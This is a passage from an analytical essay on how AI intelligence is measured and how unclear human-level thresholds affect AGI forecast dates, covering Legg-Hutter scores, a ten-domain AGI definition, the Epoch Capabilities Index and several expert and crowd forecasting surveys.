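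The generalist's total is about 120 times the chess program's, but this does not make it 120 times as intelligent. Some environments give every agent the same reward whatever it does. If we add one that always gives a reward of 1 and has a K of 2, both totals rise by 0.25, and the generalist's is then only 1.5 times the chess program's. The full sum includes many such environments. So even a measure that starts from zero reward would not justify rating a system at "12.4 HIU".

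Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because K is not computable. Eden thought this quantity hard, if not impossible, to establish. To show that a 100-bit program is the shortest description of an environment, a tester would have to run every shorter program and check its output. Some would still be running after a year, and no general method can tell which of those will ever stop. So a tester who finds a short description can't, in general, prove that it is the shortest. Legg and Hutter accept this and offer Υ as a definition. They suggest that a practical test could generate environments at random and weight an agent's score in each by the length of its program.

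Legg and Hutter don't know where a human would rank on their measure. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score almost as well.

### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Theorists fix the language by choosing a reference machine, an idealised general-purpose computer. If that machine has a built-in command for chess, chess can be described in very few bits. Suppose chess takes 1 bit and the two button games take 6 and 8 bits. The weights become 1/2, 1/64 and 1/256. The generalist now scores 0.065 and the chess program 0.5, so the ranking has reversed although neither agent has changed.

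Switching reference machines lengthens a shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two machines. But even a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that rankings could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

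Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the measure is "entirely subjective", because an agent's score depends on the choice of reference machine. They start with AIXI, which has the highest possible score on its own reference machine. They then describe an environment that never rewards an agent that opens with AIXI's first action and gives full reward to any agent that opens differently. On a reference machine that gives this environment 99% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent with a different first action scores at least 0.99. A related construction brings any computable agent's score as close to the maximum as one likes, even if the agent does nothing.

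That is a strong phrase for a result about rigged machines. Someone could also invent a metric that makes a mouse larger than a whale, but nobody would use it. Leike and Hutter call their machines unnatural and hope the result will guide a search for natural ones. But nobody has a working definition of "natural", and the best-known attempt to find one failed. I still expect any ordinary programming language to rank a capable generalist above a chess program. A close comparison, such as one between a person and a language model with different strengths, could easily depend on the language, because choosing a language is still a way of choosing the weights, though a less visible one.

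Leike and Hutter also prove that for any agent, there is an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes everything else. So across all computable environments, no agent dominates any other, and even a very simple agent would outperform a superintelligence in some environment. The argument from dominance therefore makes sense only over a limited list of domains. The words "of interest" in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence provide such a limit, and without one no machine could satisfy a definition based on dominance.

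### The continuum reply

Genewein and colleagues place AGI and superintelligence on a continuum of Legg-Hutter scores, with AIXI at the upper end. They say they don't use the score literally, but they use it to argue that if superintelligence lies far enough above AGI, nobody has to say exactly where either begins.

The continuum, like the container ship example, is a good answer to the objection that superintelligence is meaningless because human level has no sharp edge. It also gives some reason to doubt that progress must stop near human level, since nothing in the formula makes that level special.

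The score is much less help with dates. A forecaster who accepts a vague threshold still has to know how wide the vague region is and how fast AI is crossing it. The score can't supply either figure, because nobody has placed a person or a current model on it. The order along the continuum also depends on the reference machine. Genewein and colleagues mention that one could restrict the measure to tasks of current and future human interest. That would make it more relevant, but humans would again be choosing the tasks, and a strict version would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI.

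Their more important caveat in practice is that the score rises smoothly with computing power only for ideal algorithms, while real systems may have uneven abilities compared with humans. A real system might pass people in mathematics years before it passes them in something else, and the continuum gives no basis for choosing between those dates. Their report is about what happens after AGI, whenever that comes, so the missing date is a problem only for readers who use the argument to defend a forecast.

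### Ten abilities with equal weights

Psychology offers a more practical source of weights than a reference machine. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's, and scores progress towards it from 0 to 100%. The team of 33 includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about language models.

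Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from over a century of factor analyses. Most major IQ tests now follow it, at least implicitly. One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and defined ten domains from the rest. Each domain counts for 10% of the total.

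| Domain (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 several times, so the pattern across abilities is now more interesting than the total. Between 2023 and 2025, the mathematics score rose to full marks and the reasoning score rose from 0 to 7, while the memory storage score stayed at 0. The storage tests include tasks such as repeating a grocery list heard earlier or naming a person met the day before.

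Hendrycks and colleagues gave the domains equal weight to prioritise breadth, and acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Some of the weights within the domains are also odd. Drawing circles quickly with a mouse counts for 1% of the total, as much as planning does. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, credits the definition with using a theory that the definition's proponents cannot revise to suit themselves, but notes that they were still free to choose the weights, the conditions for testing memory and the rule for adding up the scores.

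The conditions for testing memory matter because developers have found ways around the missing ability, such as having a model reread a long record of earlier work or search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. They have a point, since a person with amnesia who keeps an excellent diary still has amnesia. But an employer might reasonably care only about whether the task is done correctly.

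The human level on this scale is set by definition. A score of 100% stands for a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a college degree implies. Many graduates would presumably score lower, since the list runs from calculus to keeping a musical beat. The scale also stops at 100%. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a later model that proves a famous conjecture can't score higher in that subject. The score might be used to date AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, but not superintelligence.

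Forecasting when an AI will score 100% doesn't require agreement on how to weight the domains. No domain can score above its maximum, so a weighted average with positive weights reaches 100% only when every domain does. Lower scores do depend on the weights, so reading GPT-5's 57% as "more than halfway" requires a defense of the weights used.

### Two kinds of average

Hendrycks and colleagues compare overall intelligence to an engine's horsepower, and say that both are limited by their weakest components. But their score is a total, so a system without long-term memory could still get 90%, whereas an engine without a fuel pump delivers no horsepower. They admit this, warn that the total could be misleading, and recommend publishing the full profile of abilities with it.

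Suppose a system scores 90 in eight domains and 1 in the other two. The arithmetic mean is (8 × 90 + 2 × 1) / 10, or about 72. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is about 37. The two means also respond differently to improvements. If developers raise the eight strong scores to 100, the arithmetic mean rises to about 80 and the geometric mean to about 40. If they instead raise the two weak scores to 10, the arithmetic mean rises only to 74, while the geometric mean rises to about 58.

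Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean lets a very high score in one area make up for complete failure in another. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*. Each score is raised to the power *p*, and the average is the *p*-th root of the mean of the results. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and as *p* approaches 0 the average approaches the geometric mean. Setting *p* to −1 gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter than both and would give the example system a score of about 5. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

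Fourati is right about compensation, but the stricter averages don't handle zeros well. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are, and GPT-5 has a zero for memory storage. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with 10⁻⁶, and reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, from a profile he totals at 58 instead of 57. With the scores in the table, written as fractions of 1, I get about 15%. Replacing the zero with 0.01 would give 39%, and 10⁻¹² would give 4%. Nobody knows whether GPT-5 has a hundredth or a trillionth of an educated adult's memory storage, and it's unclear what either would mean. The geometric mean needs each ability to be measured on a scale where zero means none of that ability, and a checklist of tasks does not provide such a scale.

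As outside support, Fourati also notes that GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, depending on the version, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on unrelated tests aren't comparable. The same reasoning would put GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 95.8% on those puzzles a year later, within a few points of AGI.

Which average is better depends on what the system is for. If a job needs all ten abilities at once, a missing one ruins the result, so a strict average is more accurate. The arithmetic mean is fairer if an office can give each task to whichever person or machine does it best. The choice again doesn't change what a score of 100% requires, since all of these averages reach 100% only when every domain does.

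### Levels and profiles

Google DeepMind has mostly avoided combining abilities into a single score. In 2023 a team there led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed five levels of AGI, based on how a system compares with people across most cognitive tasks. The lowest level is "Emerging". The second, "Competent", requires a system to reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults. The next two require the 90th and 99th percentiles, and the last requires the system to outperform everyone. Genewein and colleagues equate their definition of AGI with the "Competent" level, but they describe it as the median human's performance, which is a different standard. In translation, for example, the median adult with the relevant skill is fluent in two languages, but the median human may not be.

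Percentiles rank a system against people on an ordinal scale. They need no numerical weights, but whether a system is competent at "most" abilities depends on how the abilities are divided. A system at the 99th percentile on six abilities out of ten and hopeless at the other four would be at least competent at most of them. If one of its weak abilities were split into three, it would be competent at only half. The top level also doesn't distinguish a machine slightly better than the best human from one that is vastly better.

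The company's 2026 cognitive framework divides cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and compares a system's performance on each with the spread among adults. This seems the most defensible way to represent human ability, because it shows a range on each faculty instead of one point on a combined scale. But it gives a forecaster ten possible dates for superintelligence and no rule for choosing among them.

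### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines test results into a single number, using weights derived from the results themselves. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind who wanted to compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmarks. Their data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

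They assume that each model has one ability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

When a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the model should score 50%. A steep slope means scores rise quickly around that point, so the benchmark separates models of similar ability well. Educational testers use this kind of formula to compare students who sat different exams. A computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

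Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 1. On the easier one, model A scores 50% and model B scores 88%. The formula gives 88% when ability exceeds difficulty by 2, so B is 2 units above A. On the harder one, B scores 50% and model C scores 73%, so C is 1 unit above B. The second benchmark is therefore 2 units harder than the first, and C is 3 units above A, even though A and C share no benchmark. With enough overlapping results, the method can place models from many years apart on the same scale.

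The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's overview. Epoch AI includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end give little information about ability. It also publishes a 90% interval for each model.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that describing each model by a single ability is a simplification, but it works fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains about 81% of the variation on average. It fails to capture some patterns, including the familiar strength of Claude models in coding and their weakness in vision.

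People choose the tests before the weights are calculated from the data. Ho and colleagues think their collection of tests probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even with the same questions and models. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

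### What a score of 174 means

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026, according to that month's *Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter. The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record a week later. In June, the best score was 161, for Claude Fable 5 (ProPakistani, 2026). Epoch AI estimated in September that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

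GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and has a score of 150 by definition. At 14 points a year, the rise from 150 to 174 would have taken about 21 months, but it took 15. A few record scores above the trend suggest faster progress, and the evidence is stronger when other measures agree, but this kind of index can show an acceleration that didn't happen. Ho and colleagues simulated data in which progress never sped up, and their detection method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

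The score of 174 is meaningful only relative to other scores on the same scale. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Doubling them all and halving the slopes has no effect either. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

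The original paper instead set zero at the difficulty of an old benchmark called WinoGrande. On that scale GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, which is 66% higher. If we stretch and shift the scale so that the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, GPT-4 scores about 125, and GPT-5's score is only 20% higher. Both scales fit the evidence equally well. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark for computer science research, adapts the method and sets zero at the score of a model called Kimi K2.7, which doesn't mean that the model has no ability.

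The ECI is therefore an interval scale at best, like temperature in Celsius. It can show that one model is further ahead than another, or that one gap is twice as large as another, but not that one model is twice as intelligent. The equal steps are also partly a convention, because they depend on the assumed S-shaped curve. Epoch AI describes a 10-point gain as equally impressive anywhere on the scale "in theory", but adds that other things we care about may not rise in step with the score. When the index was launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still held, the 24-point gain since GPT-5 would mean a time horizon about 28 times as long. The score itself has risen by 16%, but neither figure measures how much intelligence has increased.

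The scale has no human level either. Epoch AI fits it to AI models, and it has no maximum. *FrontierCS 2* does score each agent against a human reference solution, but the reference gets no score of its own because it cannot outperform itself.

*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds human baselines to the existing framework, from crowdworkers to experts with PhDs and top performers. These baselines help readers understand roughly what a score means, but they are less useful for finding a single human level, because different tests are easy for people and for models.

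Even two benchmarks of equal difficulty can imply different human levels on the ECI. Epoch AI puts both WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the original ARC-AGI puzzles at a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. If people scored 80% on each, the formula predicts that a model would match them at an ECI of about 152 on ARC-AGI and about 163 on WeirdML. Those human levels are 11 points apart, and a record of 174 is above both. On a test that people find easy and models find very hard, the human level could be well above 174.

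## How much an unclear human level changes a forecast date

Epoch AI's top score has been rising by about 14 points a year. At that pace, if two human levels are 11 points apart, a model would pass the higher one about nine months after the lower one. Most AI forecasts are uncertain by far more than that. Whether an unclear human level ruins a forecast depends on how long AI takes to cross the unclear region, and estimating that time requires less than premise 1 suggests.

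### What a crossing date requires

Converting test scores and the human-level threshold to a different scale doesn't change when models reach it, just as water reaches 60 degrees Celsius at the same moment it reaches 140 degrees Fahrenheit. Suppose a forecaster sets human level at 188 on the Epoch index, 14 points above the November record of 174. If scores rise 14 points a year, models will reach that level in a year. Subtracting 100 from every score and doubling the result changes the record to 148, the threshold to 176 and the pace to 28 points a year, so the crossing is still a year away. Cubing every score would make equal steps unequal, but models would still cross the cubed threshold on the same day.

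An ordinal scale is therefore enough to record a crossing, which takes only an order and a threshold. Premise 4 still has some force, because the human and the machine have to appear in the same order. But they need to be comparable only at the threshold, which doesn't have to be a score. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is mainly about when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, which it defines as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Nobody has to measure intelligence to know whether a company would make that choice, though outsiders might struggle to find out.

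Predicting when AI will cross a threshold also requires a scale on which progress has been regular enough to extrapolate. Suppose the best time horizon was 4 hours a year ago and is 16 hours now, and the threshold is a working month, or about 167 hours. Two forecasters can use this same data and threshold and still get very different dates. One who assumes the horizon grows by 12 hours a year expects to wait 12.6 years. One who assumes it keeps doubling twice a year expects the remaining 3.4 or so doublings to take 1.7 years.

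The forecast date does depend on the scale here, but evidence can help settle which scale to use. METR's record since 2019 looks much more like steady doubling than like a fixed number of extra hours each year. The trend could still break, but that is true of any trend and would be true even if intelligence had a perfect unit.

### Speeding up and slowing down

"Twice as intelligent" requires a ratio scale. "Accelerating" requires equal steps, and people often use the word without checking whether their scale has them.

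*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences that shows how much this can matter. Respondents estimated what share of paid human tasks AI could feasibly automate at the time and in the future. The table gives their median answers, with the share left for humans in the last column.

| Years after 2018 | AI could do | Left for humans |
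|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.5% | 78.5% |
| 5 | 40% | 60% |
| 10 | 60% | 40% |
| 25 | 90% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 1% |

Measured by the middle column, the respondents expected progress to slow from 4 percentage points a year between years 5 and 10 to about a third of a point a year after year 25. In the last column, the share left for humans halves every 7.5 years, both as it falls from 40% to 10% over 15 years and as it falls from 10% to 1% over the next 25. The same answers can therefore be read as a near standstill or a steady pace, but AI reaches 90% in 2043 and 99% in 2068 on either reading.

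Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If each tenfold increase adds a fixed amount of capability, capability grows in a straight line. If capability is proportional to compute, it grows exponentially. They think nobody can be certain which will happen. But if an achievement takes 1,000 times today's effective compute, it is about three years away in both cases.

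### The sensitivity rule

Suppose a score stands at *s* and rises by *r* a year. It reaches a threshold *T* after (*T* − *s*)/*r* years. For two forecasters with different thresholds, the current score cancels out when we subtract one date from the other, which leaves

shift in date = disagreement about the threshold / rate of progress.

A 28-point disagreement about the human level moves the forecast date by two years if scores rise 14 index points a year, and by twenty years if they rise 1.4 points a year. An unclear human level is therefore a much bigger problem in a slow field than in a fast one.

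With time horizons, we count doublings instead of points. If one forecaster requires a horizon of one month and another requires one year, their thresholds differ by a factor of 12, or about 3.6 doublings. Their forecast dates then differ by about 25 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or about 14 months if it doubles every four.

Other sources of uncertainty are often larger than the threshold. The AI Futures Project prefers to date the Automated Coder using "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts the present uplift at 2, expects the excess over 1 to double every five months, and thinks an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. In the group's full model, the required uplift is 32, which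 adds only about three and a half months.

Uncertainty about present-day AI matters much more. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible figure for today, while Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 gave an average of 4. With the other numbers unchanged, the wait is about 44 months with the low figure and 13 months with the high one. People who agree on what they are waiting for can therefore still disagree about the date by two and a half years, because they don't know how much AI helps programmers now.

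*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, it never becomes infinite. But if the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4/0.1 = 40 months. The group thinks disagreement about whether doublings will speed up like this can lead to vastly different predictions, which is one reason it added uplift and company revenue as alternative measures.

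### If some abilities stall

The rule assumes steady progress between the two thresholds. But an index can rise steadily while one ability hardly improves, and then the forecast date depends heavily on whether human level means a good average or a good score on every ability.

Suppose AI is 28 points short of a human on each of ten abilities. Nine improve by 14 points a year and the tenth by 1.4. AI's average score rises by 12.74 points a year and reaches the human's in about 2.2 years, but the tenth ability takes 20 years. If the tenth stops improving, the average still reaches the human's in about 2.2 years, but AI never matches the human on all ten. Dominance, which requires AI to match the human on every ability, avoids arguments about weights, but it makes the date depend entirely on the slowest ability, which may barely affect a combined score.

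If AI takes over much of AI research, progress could speed up, making the gap between two thresholds shorter than the current rate implies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that AI was doing 26% of the company's research and development largely on its own by August 2026, up from 1% in March. If the pace doubled just after AI crossed the first threshold, a two-year gap would shrink to one year. But faster average progress doesn't guarantee faster progress on every ability, so AI could still be far from meeting a strict definition.

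### The latest forecasts

The AI Futures Project published another update in November 2026. Its title includes the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to the reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). Other recent forecasts range much more widely.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has separate questions for a weak and a strong definition of AGI. Both require a single system to pass a list of tests, but the strong definition's tests are harder and include assembling a model car, which software alone cannot do. In late October 2026, the median forecasts were September 2027 for "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for "general" AI.

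The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). It counts an AI as AGI if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human's cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast for when was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier.

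AI Impacts asks published AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines that are better and cheaper than people at every task. Its newest survey came out in September 2026, but the analysis uses answers that 1,580 researchers gave in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the researchers thought HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. When they were asked about automating every occupation instead, the year was 2098.

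| Forecasters | When they answered | Threshold | Median, or year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | October 2026 | Weakly general AI | 2027 |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | General AI | 2030 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | HLMI, every task | 2042 |
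| AI researchers | December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 |

The table is evidence that differing definitions do not explain the whole spread from 2027 to 2098. HLMI covers physical as well as mental tasks, allows no exceptions, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. It looks harder to reach than LEAP's AGI, so it should come later. Yet the AI researchers gave it a date eight years earlier than the LEAP experts gave AGI, even though the researchers answered before the progress of 2025 and early 2026. Something other than the threshold must account for the difference, such as who answered or how the organisers asked.

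The two Metaculus questions are a better comparison, because they appear on the same site and attract similar numbers of forecasters. Their medians are now about 38 months apart, down from about 57 months in early 2025, when the page for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* showed October 2027 for weak AGI and July 2032 for general AI. The narrowing fits the sensitivity rule if forecasters now expect faster progress, though they may have changed their minds about how hard the remaining tests are.

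News can also move these dates without any change in definition. In June 2026 the Metaculus median for weak AGI was June 2028, more than nine months earlier than the median had been about four months before.

A third Metaculus question is about how long the first superintelligence will take to follow weak AGI. The median answer is 28 months. Adding 28 months to the weak AGI median of September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. This isn't quite a contradiction, since medians don't add exactly and only 357 people answered the third question. This order could also be what Schneider would expect, if a savant system becomes superintelligent before any machine passes a test designed around human abilities.

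### Definition and framing

Rewording a question can change people's forecasts by changing which event they are forecasting or how they think about the same event. Only the first effect can show that forecasts depend on what "human level" means.

The 2018 conference survey probably has the clearest example of how a definition affects a forecast date. Its questions about 90% and 99% of tasks differ only in the percentage, but their median dates are 25 years apart.

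AI Impacts' two questions are a more famous example but a worse one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour only by 2116. Full automation means that, for every occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, machines that could do every task, as HLMI requires, should be able to do every occupation. On the most natural reading, full automation should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, but the researchers put it 69 years later.

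The sensitivity rule can't explain a gap in the wrong direction. The gap also appeared in the 2016 survey, so it isn't unique to one year. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that survey's forecasts as 122 years for full automation and 45 years for HLMI. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or thought about when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions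 not to.

If respondents included physical work in one case and left it out in the other, part of the gap comes from a difference in the definitions they had in mind. Survey designers can't remove this problem just by writing a precise definition.

The same survey also shows a framing effect. It asked half of the respondents for the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half for the probability of HLMI by a given year. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second group's within 34. Both groups read the same definition of HLMI, so the difference came from the question format.

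*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 answers. Among people asked for a year, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for full automation. Among those asked for a probability, the median was 50% within 40 years for HLMI and only 10% within 50 years for full automation. Roughly compared, both effects are large, but asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the forecast more than changing the question format does.

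Adamczewski combined the two questions and got a median of 2073. He also found evidence that people have reported the HLMI date far more widely than the full automation date. Readers who saw only the HLMI date would have thought AI researchers expected full automation much sooner than the whole survey suggests. The gap also depends on the probability chosen. For a 10% chance, the dates in the 2023 survey were only ten years apart, 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation.

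One question in the LEAP survey seemed to ask for the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but it actually asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030, according to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. The average she should expect is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 5, or about 30%, but the most likely figure is 5%. She could sensibly give either answer, but only the average is close to her probability of rapid progress. The LEAP team corrected its description of the question but maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

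The panel's AGI question has a similar complication, because it asks when most panelists will *agree* that AGI exists. If they take five years to be convinced, the date will be five years after the system arrives.

### Disagreement that survives a shared definition

Unclear thresholds probably don't cause most of the disagreement about dates, because people still disagree substantially when they are all given the same precise threshold. LEAP asked when an AI model would complete software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, with 80% success on METR's benchmark. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the general public.

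During the survey, METR put the 80% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching the eight-hour threshold from there takes about 1.4 more doublings, or 5 to 10 months at the two doubling rates used above. The people who answered 2030 or later may have expected progress to slow a great deal, or may not have been thinking in terms of doublings.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares well-known forecasters who define the milestone in roughly the same way, as AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch acknowledges that this definition fits some of their forecasts only loosely. Their median dates still differ widely, although everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved their date earlier.

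Part of the disagreement is about how much we can infer from test results about the rest of the world. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median forecast for AGI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. In the survey Epoch AI analysed, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the results of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. Forecasters can evidently agree about next year's benchmark scores while differing by decades on when AI will reach human level.

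The date also depends on who is asked. In that 2025 forecasting exercise, the median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 gave 2042 for HLMI. HLMI is harder to reach because it also requires physical tasks and low cost, but people who volunteer for an AI forecasting exercise may also expect faster progress than the average researcher.

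### From far away and close up

One reply to the argument is that forecasters didn't need a sharp definition while AI was obviously far below human level. Bostrom told TRT World that differences between definitions "didn't matter much" then, but that "details of the terrain come into view" as one gets closer. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in June 2026 by comparing AGI with driving to the Bay Area. A driver leaving New York can head west before choosing between San Francisco and Oakland, but must eventually choose.

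The sensitivity rule supports this reply, with a qualification. If progress is steady, a disagreement about the threshold that shifts the date by two years does so however far away the threshold is. But two years is a small part of a 50-year forecast and most of a three-year one. A government would do much the same whether it expected AGI in 50 years or 52, whereas it might act differently if it expected AGI in one year rather than three.

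The reply works only if the unclear region is small compared with the distance to it. In the 2018 conference survey, respondents forecast 90% automation in 25 years and 99% in 50. The choice of threshold therefore doubled the forecast wait, even though both thresholds were still decades away.

In early October 2026, Cybernews surveyed a small sample of 103 researchers, using a single definition of AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed and 24.3% expected it within two years, while 3.9% thought it impossible. Respondents who think AGI already exists and those who expect to wait years may agree about what current models can do and disagree only about whether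 that counts as AGI.

A dated forecast can also be too vague to check. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027", which it did not define. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), asks how anyone will mark it. Benaich marks his predictions each year, and he counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Under his rule, a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them to count as right. "AGI 2027" has no conditions, so in a year he could reasonably call it right or wrong without learning anything new about AI.

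Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* settles disputes over whether a system meets the criteria for weak AGI by a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. The date that counts is the day someone first publicly described the system, even if the judges decide much later, so forecasts can include past dates. In late October 2026, the forecasters' range for weak AGI began on 23 September 2026, about a month earlier. They evidently thought there was a fair chance that an existing system would turn out to have qualified. This procedure gives forecasters a definite event to predict, but "weakly general" remains just as arbitrary.

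### Why vagueness favours neither early nor late dates

The fact that nobody can measure human-level AI doesn't imply that it is a long way off, though people sometimes infer this. If we don't know where the human level is, AI may already have passed it.

The argument weakens confident late forecasts as much as confident early ones. A sceptic might be 90% sure that human-level AI will come after 2050 because she has a strict threshold in mind. Suppose she then accepts that a middling threshold and a loose one are as reasonable as her strict one. She gives the middling one a 20% chance of being met only after 2050, and the loose one no chance, because models have already met it. If she weights the three equally, her confidence in a date after 2050 falls to (90 + 20 + 0)/3, or about 37%.

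An enthusiast might be 90% sure of human-level AI by 2030 on the loose threshold, 20% sure on the middling one and certain that it won't happen by then on the strict one. Averaged equally over the three, his confidence also falls, to 37%. Neither forecaster has reason to adopt the other's view, but both have to be less sure or say which threshold they mean.

Strict thresholds can move a forecast date later almost without limit, whereas the loosest ones can only put it in the recent past. Even so, disagreement about the definition is not a reason to expect a late date. A late date under a strict threshold has to be supported by evidence that some ability is improving slowly, such as repeated failures on the same kind of task.

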